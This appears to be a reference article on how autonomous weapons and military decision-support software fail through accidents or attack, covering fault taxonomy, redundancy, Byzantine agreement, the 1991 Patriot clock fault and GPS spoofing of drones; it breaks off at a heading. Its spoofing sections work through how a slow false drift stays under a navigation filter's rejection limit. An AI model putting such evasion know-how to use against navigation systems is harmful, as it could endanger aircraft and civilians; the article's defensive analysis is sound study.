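# Cyber-attack and deliberate faults in autonomous military decision software

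## What autonomous military software decides and how it fails

Armed forces use software to steer weapons, recognise targets and advise commanders on what to attack. This software can fail by accident or because an adversary interferes with it. An adversary may send false signals to its sensors, or tamper with its training data, code or chips long before it reaches a battlefield. The engineering field of dependability developed to deal with breakdowns and honest mistakes, and for a long time it used a separate vocabulary from computer security, which developed to deal with adversaries.

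### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a similar definition from the US Department of Defense, which also includes weapons that an operator can override. A group of government experts that met in Geneva under a UN weapons convention provisionally agreed on similar terms in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which requires that the weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". The definition depends on what the weapon does, so some weapons qualify even though they use no artificial intelligence (AI). A drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision by remote control does not qualify, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling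 to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where.

Most autonomous weapons have been defensive. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. People supervise such systems and let them fire on their own only when an attack comes too fast for a human to respond. Academic writers call this supervisory position "on the loop". A person who has to choose the target is "in the loop", which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category. The only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that picked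 and attacked targets on their own were loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. People set the area, the loitering time and the category of target in advance.

A current example is the Turkish Kamankeş 1, a small jet-powered munition that a larger drone releases in flight. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, report that its maker, Baykar, advertises camera guidance that finds and attacks targets by itself at ranges beyond 100 kilometres. If that is accurate, no human is involved after launch, but advertising is a weak guide. The maker of the Russian KUB munition also claimed AI recognition, and Wilson and Donnelly cite an analysis of its documentation that suggests something nearer to an ordinary satellite-guided weapon with a simple image lock. They also describe kits on Ukrainian drones that let the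 pilot fly to the area and draw a box around a target on the screen, after which software flies the last stretch without satellite navigation or a video link. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above, even though much of the software may be the same. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons in combat, but public information often doesn't show how much a human decided in any given attack.

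A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program proposes a weapon and munition for each target. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

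The value of that approval depends partly on how much time staff have to judge each recommendation. According to Tom's Hardware, a US vice admiral put Maven's capacity at 1,000 recommendations an hour. One army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This figure is calculated from two separate claims, not observed, and staff need not act on everything the software proposes. Even so, Maven is heavily used. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that a Pentagon official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day.

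### The decision chain of a loitering munition

In a hypothetical attack, a crew launches a loitering munition against trucks at an enemy supply depot. Before launch, the crew loads the area where the munition may attack, the time when it must abort, and the category of target, a truck model that the enemy army drives. Nobody intervenes after launch. The steps from the munition's sensors to its final dive make up its decision chain.

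The software's first task is navigation. A satellite receiver calculates the munition's position from the timing of faint signals from GPS or a similar system. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, from which a program can calculate how far the munition has moved since its last known position. The inertial unit needs no outside signal, but its small errors accumulate. Hand-written code combines the satellite and inertial readings into a single position estimate.

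More hand-written code steers by that estimate. According to Wilson and Donnelly, drones usually have two control loops. One compares the current position with the desired one and sets a velocity, and the other converts the velocity into thrust and corrects for wind. Neither loop has access to the true position. Let *p* be the true position, *p* + *d* the estimate, where *d* is its error, and *g* the point to which the munition should fly. The loops keep correcting until the estimate equals *g*. Then *p* + *d* = *g*, so the munition is really at *g* − *d*. If the estimate is 400 metres too far east, the munition therefore flies 400 metres too far west, even if the steering code has no faults.

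Over the patrol area, the camera supplies images and target recognition begins. Unlike the earlier steps, this one doesn't rely on an engineer's description of what a truck looks like. The recogniser is a learned model, typically a convolutional neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers that together respond to visual patterns. Developers run labelled images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and empty landscape through it, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the labels. The model then computes a score for each category when it receives a new image. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that its performance fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. In 2017 they still regarded machine learning in weapons as experimental. Nine years later, Wilson and Donnelly treat learned recognisers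 as the normal basis of drone targeting, often with infrared and radar data alongside the camera image. Some cases are still hard, and they give the example of a tank under trees and a farm tractor in almost the same spot.

The engagement rules are hand-written code again. In the hypothetical munition they permit an attack only if all of these conditions hold:

- the recogniser's score for the permitted category is at or above a threshold that the designers chose;
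- the computed position of the object lies inside the permitted area;
- the time limit has not run out.

The software computes the object's position starting from the munition's estimate of its own position, so the inaccuracy *d* affects the calculation again here. If the conditions are met, guidance code keeps the object in the centre of the image, and the munition dives and detonates.

In this design only the recogniser is learned, but which parts are learned varies between weapons. Some newer drones also use learned models to navigate when satellite signals are jammed, matching data from their cameras and other sensors to landmarks and terrain.

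### From a fault to a wrong strike

The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong in such a chain comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give the dependability and security communities one set of terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a false position estimate in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a wrong line of code, a damaged circuit or a tampered training set. The definition includes "adjudged" because errors and failures occur in or around the machine, but somebody has to infer the fault, usually afterwards.

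Suppose a programming mistake makes a munition's navigation code apply a correction twice when satellite signals return after an interruption. The mistake is a fault, and it stays dormant on every flight without an interruption, which may include all the test flights. On one flight, a ridge blocks the signals for a minute. When they return, the faulty code runs and the position estimate jumps to a point 400 metres east of the munition's true position. The fault is now active, and the wrong estimate is the error it has produced.

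The navigation component fails when its code passes the false estimate to other parts of the munition. Avižienis and colleagues treat one component's failure as an external fault for each component that depends on it. The steering code brings the estimate onto the planned patrol route, which puts the real aircraft 400 metres to the west, over a village. The camera works, and the recogniser correctly gives a high score to a truck in the street, because a local baker owns an old truck of the army's model. Only the area limit protects the village. The munition calculates that the truck is inside the depot, so the check passes and the munition dives. One wrong line has led to a wrong strike, although every component after the navigation code worked as its designers intended. The crew gets no warning, so in the paper's terms this is an "unsignaled" failure.

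Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy may catch the error, or the system may never use the faulty part of its state. Comparing the camera image with a stored map might have exposed the jump, and if the street had been empty, the jump would have had no consequences. A human can also provide redundancy. If Maven marks a school as a weapons store and an officer rejects the recommendation, the software has failed, but the larger system of software and staff has not.

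Under the definition used by Avižienis and colleagues, a weapon can meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes the intended function badly. If the designers never considered that civilians might drive the army's model of truck, a munition that hits a civilian's truck inside the depot has followed its rules but still failed. This kind of failure is harder to identify in learned recognisers, because no complete written statement defines what "looks like an enemy truck" should mean, and engineers often can't trace the error to a single number in the model.

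### How an attacker gets in

A counterfeit satellite signal could shift the estimate by the same 400 metres as the programming mistake. The error would pass through the munition in the same way and the baker would still die, but the fault would be external and deliberate. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in FAS's *Weapons autonomy*, lists software coding errors and malfunctions alongside enemy cyber-attack and infiltration of industry as causes of failure.

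An external fault can normally harm a system only if the system has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables an external one to cause harm. In the example, the vulnerability is a receiver that accepts any signal of the right form. Vulnerabilities are usually unintended, though designers knowingly accept some to make a system cheaper or more convenient. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to give an intruder access to a system or control over it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a dictionary that also applies the word to the vulnerability itself. The 2004 taxonomy defines an attack as a malicious external fault, but everyday usage also includes a hidden change that someone made to the code years before.

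An attacker's options depend on what he can access. An outsider with a radio transmitter or a decoy needs no password or physical contact with the munition, but he has to be within range at the right moment and can influence only what the sensors pick up. An intruder in the network can reach the computers that prepare missions, hold maps and distribute updates. If he alters the files that the crew loads before launch, radio silence in flight does not undo the changes. A decision-support system with 150 data sources and 100,000 users has a much larger network to attack, and corrupt data in any of those sources may affect its recommendations.

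A supplier can tamper with the software even earlier. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of research workshops, that autonomous systems rely on open-source software and a deep supply chain that nobody fully controls, and that they inherit the vulnerabilities of both. Much of the relevant technology comes from civilian companies. When Reuters described Palantir's Maven in March 2026, it contained Claude, a language model made by another company, Anthropic. Someone who tampers with a component at this stage may reach every weapon that contains it, but cannot control where and when each one flies, and so has to build in a condition that triggers the fault later.

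An insider already has legitimate access as a developer, maintainer or operator. Avižienis and colleagues count malicious developers and corrupt insiders among the sources of faults. They also point out that maintenance is itself a development process, so insiders can still plant faults after delivery, during each repair and each new software version.

An attacker can cause a wrong decision through the system's inputs, training, code or hardware. An input attack presents false signals or misleading objects to sensors that are working properly. A training attack tampers with the data or procedure used to train the recogniser. A code attack hides harmful instructions in the munition's programs, in their updates or in the tools that build them. A hardware attack alters a chip's circuits before delivery or physically disturbs the chip while it runs.

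## How deliberate faults differ from random ones

A programming mistake and a counterfeit satellite signal can send a munition into the same village. The attacker who transmits the signal chooses which flight to affect and which way to shift the position estimate, while nobody chooses these when the cause is a programming mistake. This difference affects how engineers can estimate the risk and which protections work.

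### Classifying faults by intent

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault is in hardware or software and whether it arises during development or use. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely. Natural faults, such as damage from a cosmic ray, occur without human involvement. The classification divides faults that people cause mainly by objective. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to cause harm. All other human-made faults are nonmalicious, including mistakes, which are unintended actions, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to cause a fault.

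The 2004 vocabulary's label for bad decisions is "deliberate", which can cause confusion. Under that label, an engineer who leaves out a check to save computing time commits a deliberate but nonmalicious fault. More commonly, a deliberate fault means one that someone introduces to cause harm, which corresponds to a malicious fault in the 2004 vocabulary. A random fault arises by chance or mistake, and nobody chooses its place, time or effect. It can still be predictable, since a wrong line of code may produce exactly the same error every time it runs.

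Ten years earlier, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted 50 documented flaws, mostly in operating systems, in a similar way in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. People had introduced 10 of the flaws maliciously, 8 on purpose but without malice, and 32 inadvertently. The 50 cases are not a representative sample, as they warn, so these numbers don't show how common sabotage is. The malicious flaws include Trojan horses, which are programs that look useful but abuse the rights of whoever runs them, and a logic bomb, which is code that stays dormant until a certain time or event.

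*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection to this list by a critic named Howard. He argues that if a system contains a virus, the flaw is the defect that let the virus in, not the virus itself. In the 2004 vocabulary, the defect is a vulnerability and the virus is a malicious fault.

### Average case and worst case

Let *x* be the circumstances of a flight, *p*(*x*) their probability and *L*(*x*) the harm that the munition does in them. The expected harm from random faults is the sum of *p*(*x*)*L*(*x*) over all circumstances. An adversary can create some of these circumstances, and if *A* is the set of those he can create, the harm to plan for is the maximum of *L*(*x*) for *x* in *A*. This maximum doesn't depend on *p*(*x*), so a very rare circumstance matters as much as a common one if the adversary can create it.

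Suppose a random navigation fault shifts the estimate by 400 metres on one flight in 1,000, in any direction with equal probability. Suppose also that at this distance the village takes up 10 of the 360 degrees around the depot. The fault then brings the munition over the village on one flight in 36,000. An adversary with a transmitter chooses the direction, so he can bring the munition over the village every time the attack works.

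The attacker may not want to cause the worst outcome. If he only wants to save his trucks, he can divert the munition to an empty field, but the crew doesn't know his aims and has to allow for the worst. The limits of *A* matter more than his aims, and they depend on his access, his equipment and his knowledge of the munition. Analysts who ignore these limits will conclude that every weapon is insecure, because someone with unlimited access can make any software do anything.

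### Redundancy and shared faults

Engineers often protect against random faults by installing several copies of a component. Suppose a munition has three navigation computers, or channels, and a voting circuit that accepts any answer on which at least two agree. Each channel fails on a given flight with probability *p* = 0.001, and the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong only if two or three channels fail:

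3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

This is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than for a single channel. The figure is slightly too high, because two broken channels may give different wrong answers and so not form a majority.

The improvement depends on the channels failing independently. Avižienis and colleagues observe that identical channels are suitable for guarding against physical faults because designers assume that hardware components fail independently. Faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors, which lead to common-mode failures. Even a few of these invalidate the calculation. If one failure in 100 has a cause that affects all three channels, the probability of a common failure is 0.00001, more than three times the figure for independent failures.

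If all three channels run a program with the same planted fault, the trigger makes them all produce the same false position, and the voting circuit accepts it. Using five channels instead of three would reduce the risk from independent failures to about 1 in 100 million, but the vote would still fail every time the trigger arrived.

A partial remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same function. If there are three programs, a saboteur has to plant matching faults in two of them. One fault may be enough, however, if it is in something the teams share, such as a specification, a map file or a tool that translates their code for the chip. Avižienis and colleagues point out that honest teams also sometimes make similar errors independently.

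An army has the same problem on a larger scale when one code base runs in a whole class of weapons. If 1,000 munitions each fail independently with probability 0.001, one fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in ten million. If the munitions instead have no random faults, but there is a 0.001 chance that all of them contain a planted fault the enemy can trigger, the average is still one failure. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and in the remaining case the army loses all 1,000 at a moment the enemy picks. The army can replace one dud, but it may have no plan for losing the entire class on the first day of a war.

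### Byzantine faults

A faulty part may also give different answers to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of this. In its puzzle, generals surrounding a city can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but he or some of them may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

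With three generals, one traitor can defeat any method. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander's order was to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. But lieutenant 1 would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent each lieutenant a different order. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to. So when the commander is the traitor and sends different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

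The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose some method allowed 3*f* generals to cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of *f* generals, because the traitor would play only *f* parts. This is impossible, so *f* traitors require at least 3*f* + 1 generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, are enough to tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has received, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

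In a computer, the commander might be a radar and the lieutenants the processors that use its data. The method assumes that every message arrives intact and that recipients know who sent it and notice when one is missing. Fixed wires inside a munition may nearly satisfy these assumptions. An enemy can attack them by jamming or impersonation when munitions coordinate by radio. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, signed messages remove the 3*f* + 1 limit, and the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors.

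Lamport and colleagues treat chance and malice differently. Against random malfunctions, they suggest that the sender sign a message *M* by multiplying it by a secret odd number *K* and keeping the remainder after division by *P*, a large power of two. A broken processor without access to *K* will produce the right signature with probability 1/*P*. Against a "malicious intelligence", they write, choosing a signature becomes a problem of cryptography. For example, if *P* = 16, *K* = 5 and *M* = 3, the signature is 15. An adversary who sees 3 and 15 can work out that *K* is 5 and then sign any order. A larger *P* makes an accidental forgery less likely, but this calculation still works whenever *M* is odd.

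The theorem allows faulty parts to do anything, but it limits their number. A planted fault in code that every processor runs exceeds that limit because it makes all of them faulty at once. Processors can also agree on a false input. If four processors compare readings from one deceived satellite receiver, they will all settle on the same false position, which is why Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate input devices for important data.

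### The Patriot clock fault

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot interceptor was launched against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the Patriot's software handled time.

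When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile will appear next and processes signals only from that area, the range gate. The prediction depends on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tenth of a second added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

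| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target was outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 11 February the US project office received data that Israeli crews had recorded from their own Patriots, showing the shift after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

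This fault was random in the sense that nobody chose it, although the arithmetic behind it was deterministic. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew of it. An adversary who knew could have exploited it without tampering with the software. He could have sent occasional missiles or feints, so that crews were afraid to switch the batteries off even for a minute, and saved his main attack until the batteries had been on for more than 20 hours. He would have needed some idea of their running time, perhaps from monitoring their radar signals. Because the batteries shared their software, an adversary who discovered the fault in one could have exploited it in all of them.

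An attacker could also have adapted to the repair, whereas the clock drifted at the same rate whether or not a correction was on its way. If the warning of 21 February had leaked, he would have known to attack within days. If crews had started to restart their systems every few hours, he could have looked for a pattern and timed his attack for the gaps.

An enemy who knew of the accidental fault could have used it only to keep a Patriot battery from engaging, not to make it fire at a friendly aircraft. A saboteur among the programmers would have had more effects to choose from and could have hidden the fault better. The accidental error grew steadily, which is why the Israeli recordings revealed it after eight hours. A planted fault could have left the range gate correct until a chosen date. Landwehr and colleagues note that both kinds can be hard to find. Inadvertent flaws tend to survive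 in parts of a program that seldom run, while a saboteur hides malicious ones on purpose, perhaps knowing how reviewers will examine the code.

Attackers can also conceal false inputs. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in machines that link software to physical processes, describes attacks that resemble ordinary sensor noise so closely that purely statistical detectors struggle to tell them apart. If a munition rejects any jump in position of more than 50 metres, random errors will sometimes exceed the limit and trigger the check, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay under it by using several jumps of 40 metres in the same direction.

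### Hard cases

The Patriot fault also shows how an accidental bug can become part of an attack. If an intruder sends a malformed message to exploit a bug, the bug remains a random fault and the message is a separate, deliberate one. But an enemy who fires a Scud at a battery whose clock has drifted sends no false input, so the only fault is the accidental one in the software. That random fault causes the failure, but the opponent determines its timing. Landwehr and colleagues consider an inadvertent flaw that an intruder exploits potentially as dangerous as malicious code. For estimating risk, the origin of a bug matters less than whether an enemy knows about it.

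Maintenance access that engineers leave in on purpose fits neither category well, because somebody chose where to put it but did not intend harm. Landwehr and colleagues class such features as intentional but nonmalicious, and in the 2004 vocabulary they are vulnerabilities that designers have accepted for convenience. The deliberate fault comes later, when an intruder uses the access. Landwehr and colleagues expect that analysts can usually tell malicious flaws from innocent ones, since nobody writes a Trojan horse by accident. That seems too optimistic for maintenance access, because a corrupt engineer could write the same code and claim it was for maintenance.

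A munition meant to attack trucks fails if it attacks an inflatable decoy, even when its camera works perfectly and delivers an accurate image. The decoy is an external fault that the enemy introduced on purpose, and the corresponding vulnerability is the recogniser's inability to tell rubber from steel. Calling this inability a fault may seem harsh if a human observer would have made the same mistake. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and a specification that named the decoys a recogniser must reject would leave less to dispute.

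Carelessness can produce the same training data as sabotage. Suppose tired workers label some farm tractors as military vehicles, and the recogniser learns to confuse the two. This is a random fault, or what Avižienis and colleagues call an incompetence fault if the workers lacked the skill for the job. If an enemy had changed the same labels, the fault would be deliberate, but the same training procedure could produce an identical model. In that case, the faults differ only in the history of the data, which inspecting the model cannot reveal. The pattern of wrong labels may hint at sabotage, because a saboteur would concentrate them where they help him. But a single misleading instruction to all the workers would also concentrate the errors.

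### Whether security needs its own concepts

The same bad data can come from an accident or an attack, so safety and security engineering arguably do not need separate concepts. The wrong strike kills the same people in either case, and some protections work against both kinds of fault. The munition's area limit, for example, works the same way whether a mistake or an enemy misled the recogniser. Avižienis and colleagues favour a single framework, partly because users need a balance of reliability, safety and security, but they keep malicious faults as a class within it.

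A deliberate fault can have the same consequences as a random one, but past failure rates can't predict how often an opponent will cause one. If 10,000 test flights produce no navigation failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that later flights resemble the tests. An opponent has good reason to make later flights different, and may leave all 10,000 test flights alone and interfere for the first time in a war.

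Avižienis and colleagues report that engineers regard numerical evaluation of security against intentional faults as unfeasible or not meaningful, because it has no widely accepted basis in probability theory. They raise the same objection to evaluating safety against accidental design faults, so the difficulty is not limited to deliberate faults. More flights under realistic conditions give useful evidence about unintentional mistakes, but much less about a planted fault, because a competent saboteur would make sure that the weapon performed well until he needed it to fail.

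The remedies also differ. Landwehr and colleagues expect code review and testing to work reasonably well if most flaws are accidental. If the important flaws are malicious, they suggest it may be more productive to hire more trustworthy programmers, look for known malicious code, and spend more on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system.

Some specifications don't use failure rates. In aerospace, according to Avižienis and colleagues, they may list the types and number of faults that a system must tolerate. Such a list is better suited to deliberate attacks than a probability is, and the 3*f* + 1 rule likewise specifies a number of faults, *f*, to tolerate. Engineers still have to justify their choice of *f*, and if all the processors run the same code, one saboteur can make them all faulty at once.

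## False signals to the navigation system

To bring the munition over the village with counterfeit signals, an attacker has to fool its satellite receiver and then the code that combines the receiver's readings with the inertial unit's.

### How a satellite receiver computes position

GPS is the American satellite navigation system, and Russia, China and the European Union run similar ones. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long a signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A one-microsecond error in the delay changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

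The receiver's own clock is much less accurate than the satellites' clocks, and its error affects all the distances equally. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

*Rᵢ* = |*sᵢ* − *r*| + *cb*

where *sᵢ* is the position of the satellite, *r* the position of the receiver, *b* the error of the receiver's clock and *c* the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. The calculation uses only the arrival times and the data in the signals. If someone makes every signal arrive when it would have arrived at another place, the solution is that other place.

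The simplest form of interference is jamming, or transmitting noise on the satellites' frequency. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to drown out. The receiver then loses its position, but it can usually report the loss, and the munition can continue on its inertial unit. Jamming may still be dangerous. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) mentions an S-100 drone that hit its control vehicle in South Korea in 2012, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference with GPS had caused the crash.

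Rebroadcasting, or meaconing, means receiving genuine signals in one place and retransmitting them. Suppose the attacker's receiving antenna is at *a*, and the signals travel a further distance *D* from there to the munition. Each measured distance becomes |*sᵢ* − *a*| + *D* + *cb*. Because *D* is the same for every satellite, the calculation absorbs it into the clock error, and the computed position is *a*, wherever the munition really is. The attacker doesn't need to understand the signals. However, a single antenna gives him only one false position, and the munition's clock will seem to jump.

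Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as real. The attacker can choose any false position and change it at will, but he must generate the signals himself. Bhatti and Humphreys (2017), in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that this is feasible with civil GPS because its signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, public documents specify their structure, and the data they carry are largely predictable. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the key.

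### How a counterfeit signal takes over

A receiver identifies each satellite by a code, which in civil GPS is a fixed pattern of ones and zeros. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming signal. Tracking loops then keep the two aligned as the satellite and receiver move. A spoofer has to get these loops to follow a counterfeit signal.

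A crude spoofer transmits strong false signals without matching them to the real ones. The receiver may lose the satellites, search again and find the counterfeits, which makes its computed position jump. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a smoother takeover, for which their laboratory at the University of Texas built a research device. The device receives the genuine signals and calculates what is reaching the target's antenna. It transmits copies that line up with them, at first too faintly to have any effect, and then makes the copies slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver's tracking loops now follow the copies, although the computed position is still correct. The operator then gradually changes the timing of the copies, which shifts the computed position. By 2012 the device had worked against every civil receiver the team had tried.

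A drone's navigation software uses other sensors besides the GPS receiver, so a spoofer who controls the receiver does not yet control the aircraft. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) consider a drone captured only when the spoofer can "eventually" specify the drone's position and velocity estimates.

### How a slow drift passes the filter

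The code that combines the sensor readings is usually a Kalman filter. At each update, it predicts the new position from the previous estimate and the motion measured by the inertial unit. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the satellite reading, by an amount that depends on how accurate the designers expect each source to be. Many filters also reject a reading that is implausibly far from the prediction.

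Suppose that a filter corrects 20 per cent of each discrepancy between the satellite position and its own estimate, and rejects discrepancies above 15 metres. For simplicity, suppose also that the inertial unit is perfect and that all positions are offsets from the munition's true position. If an attacker suddenly shifts the satellite position by 500 metres, the discrepancy is 500 metres and the filter rejects the reading. It also rejects later readings, since its estimate hasn't moved.

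If the attacker instead shifts the false position by 1 metre per update, the first discrepancy is 1 metre. The filter corrects a fifth of it, leaving 0.8 metres. The attacker adds another metre, so the next discrepancy is 1.8 metres, then 2.44. At the *n*th update, the discrepancy is 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres.

| Updates | False position (metres) | Discrepancy before correction (metres) | Error of the estimate (metres) |
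|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 46 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.0 | 496 |

The discrepancy settles at 5 metres because the 20 per cent correction then equals the 1 metre the attacker adds each time. Every reading passes the test. After 500 updates the estimate is wrong by 496 metres, and the steering code takes the munition the same distance off course in the opposite direction.

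More generally, if the filter corrects a fraction *k* of each discrepancy and rejects readings whose discrepancy exceeds a limit *T*, a steady drift of *m* metres per update settles at a discrepancy of *m*/*k*. The fastest drift that passes indefinitely is therefore *kT*, or 3 metres per update in this example. Lowering the limit reduces this maximum. With a limit of 4 metres, the filter would reject the eighth reading of the 1-metre drift. But a lower limit also rejects more genuine readings, because they differ from the prediction too. If these differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a 15-metre limit rejects about one genuine reading in 370, while a 4-metre limit rejects 42 per cent.

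A better inertial unit allows a smaller *k*. With *k* at 5 per cent, the fastest drift falls to 0.75 metres per update, and the attacker needs about four times as long to cause the same error. That delay may be enough to protect a munition that flies for only a few minutes.

Averaging the discrepancies over 25 readings should reveal the drift in the table, even if each reading is noisy. Genuine discrepancies fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel out, whereas the attacker's are all about 5 metres in one direction. However, innocent causes, such as a badly calibrated accelerometer or a steady wind that the filter doesn't model properly, can also produce discrepancies in one direction for a long time.

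A navigation filter cannot keep rejecting satellite readings indefinitely. Suppose it rejects any reading more than 15 metres from its inertial estimate. If a ridge blocks the satellites and the estimate drifts by 20 metres, the filter will reject the genuine readings when they return. Designers can let the filter reset after a long run of rejections, but it may then also accept a false position 500 metres away if an attacker keeps transmitting it.

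### The Texas drone test

On 19 June 2012, the Texas team tried its spoofer on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, a helicopter about 1.5 metres long. Its Kalman filter combined readings from a civil GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and an inertial unit. The spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres from the drone, which hovered some 18 metres above the ground.

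After taking over the receiver, the operator gave it a false velocity. The drone's estimated position moved away from its hover point, and the flight controller compensated by flying in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it descended. According to AIN's *US Investigating Spoofing* (2012), manual control stopped the descent about 3 metres above the ground.

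The Hornet Mini descended even though it measured its height only with the altimeter, not GPS. Its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so the false signal misled it. A sensor that the attacker cannot reach gives limited protection if the software mixes its readings with a false signal.

From this test and others on the university's campus, Shepard and colleagues concluded that a spoofer could control a civil drone in three dimensions for a short time. They were more cautious about lasting control. The spoofer's operator must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its controller will react and where the drone is meant to go, so making a drone crash is much easier than flying it to a chosen place.

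Shepard and colleagues say the drone was in its normal, "as sold" configuration. They expect that a drone able to detect spoofing and switch to a mode that works without GPS would be much harder to attack successfully. But something has to trigger that switch, and the smooth takeover was meant to leave no obvious sign that the signals were false.

In 2012 the team estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a device from scratch within a year. Since then, cheap programmable radios and publicly available signal simulators have made basic spoofing much easier, but an attacker still needs a way to track and control a moving aircraft.

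### The yacht test

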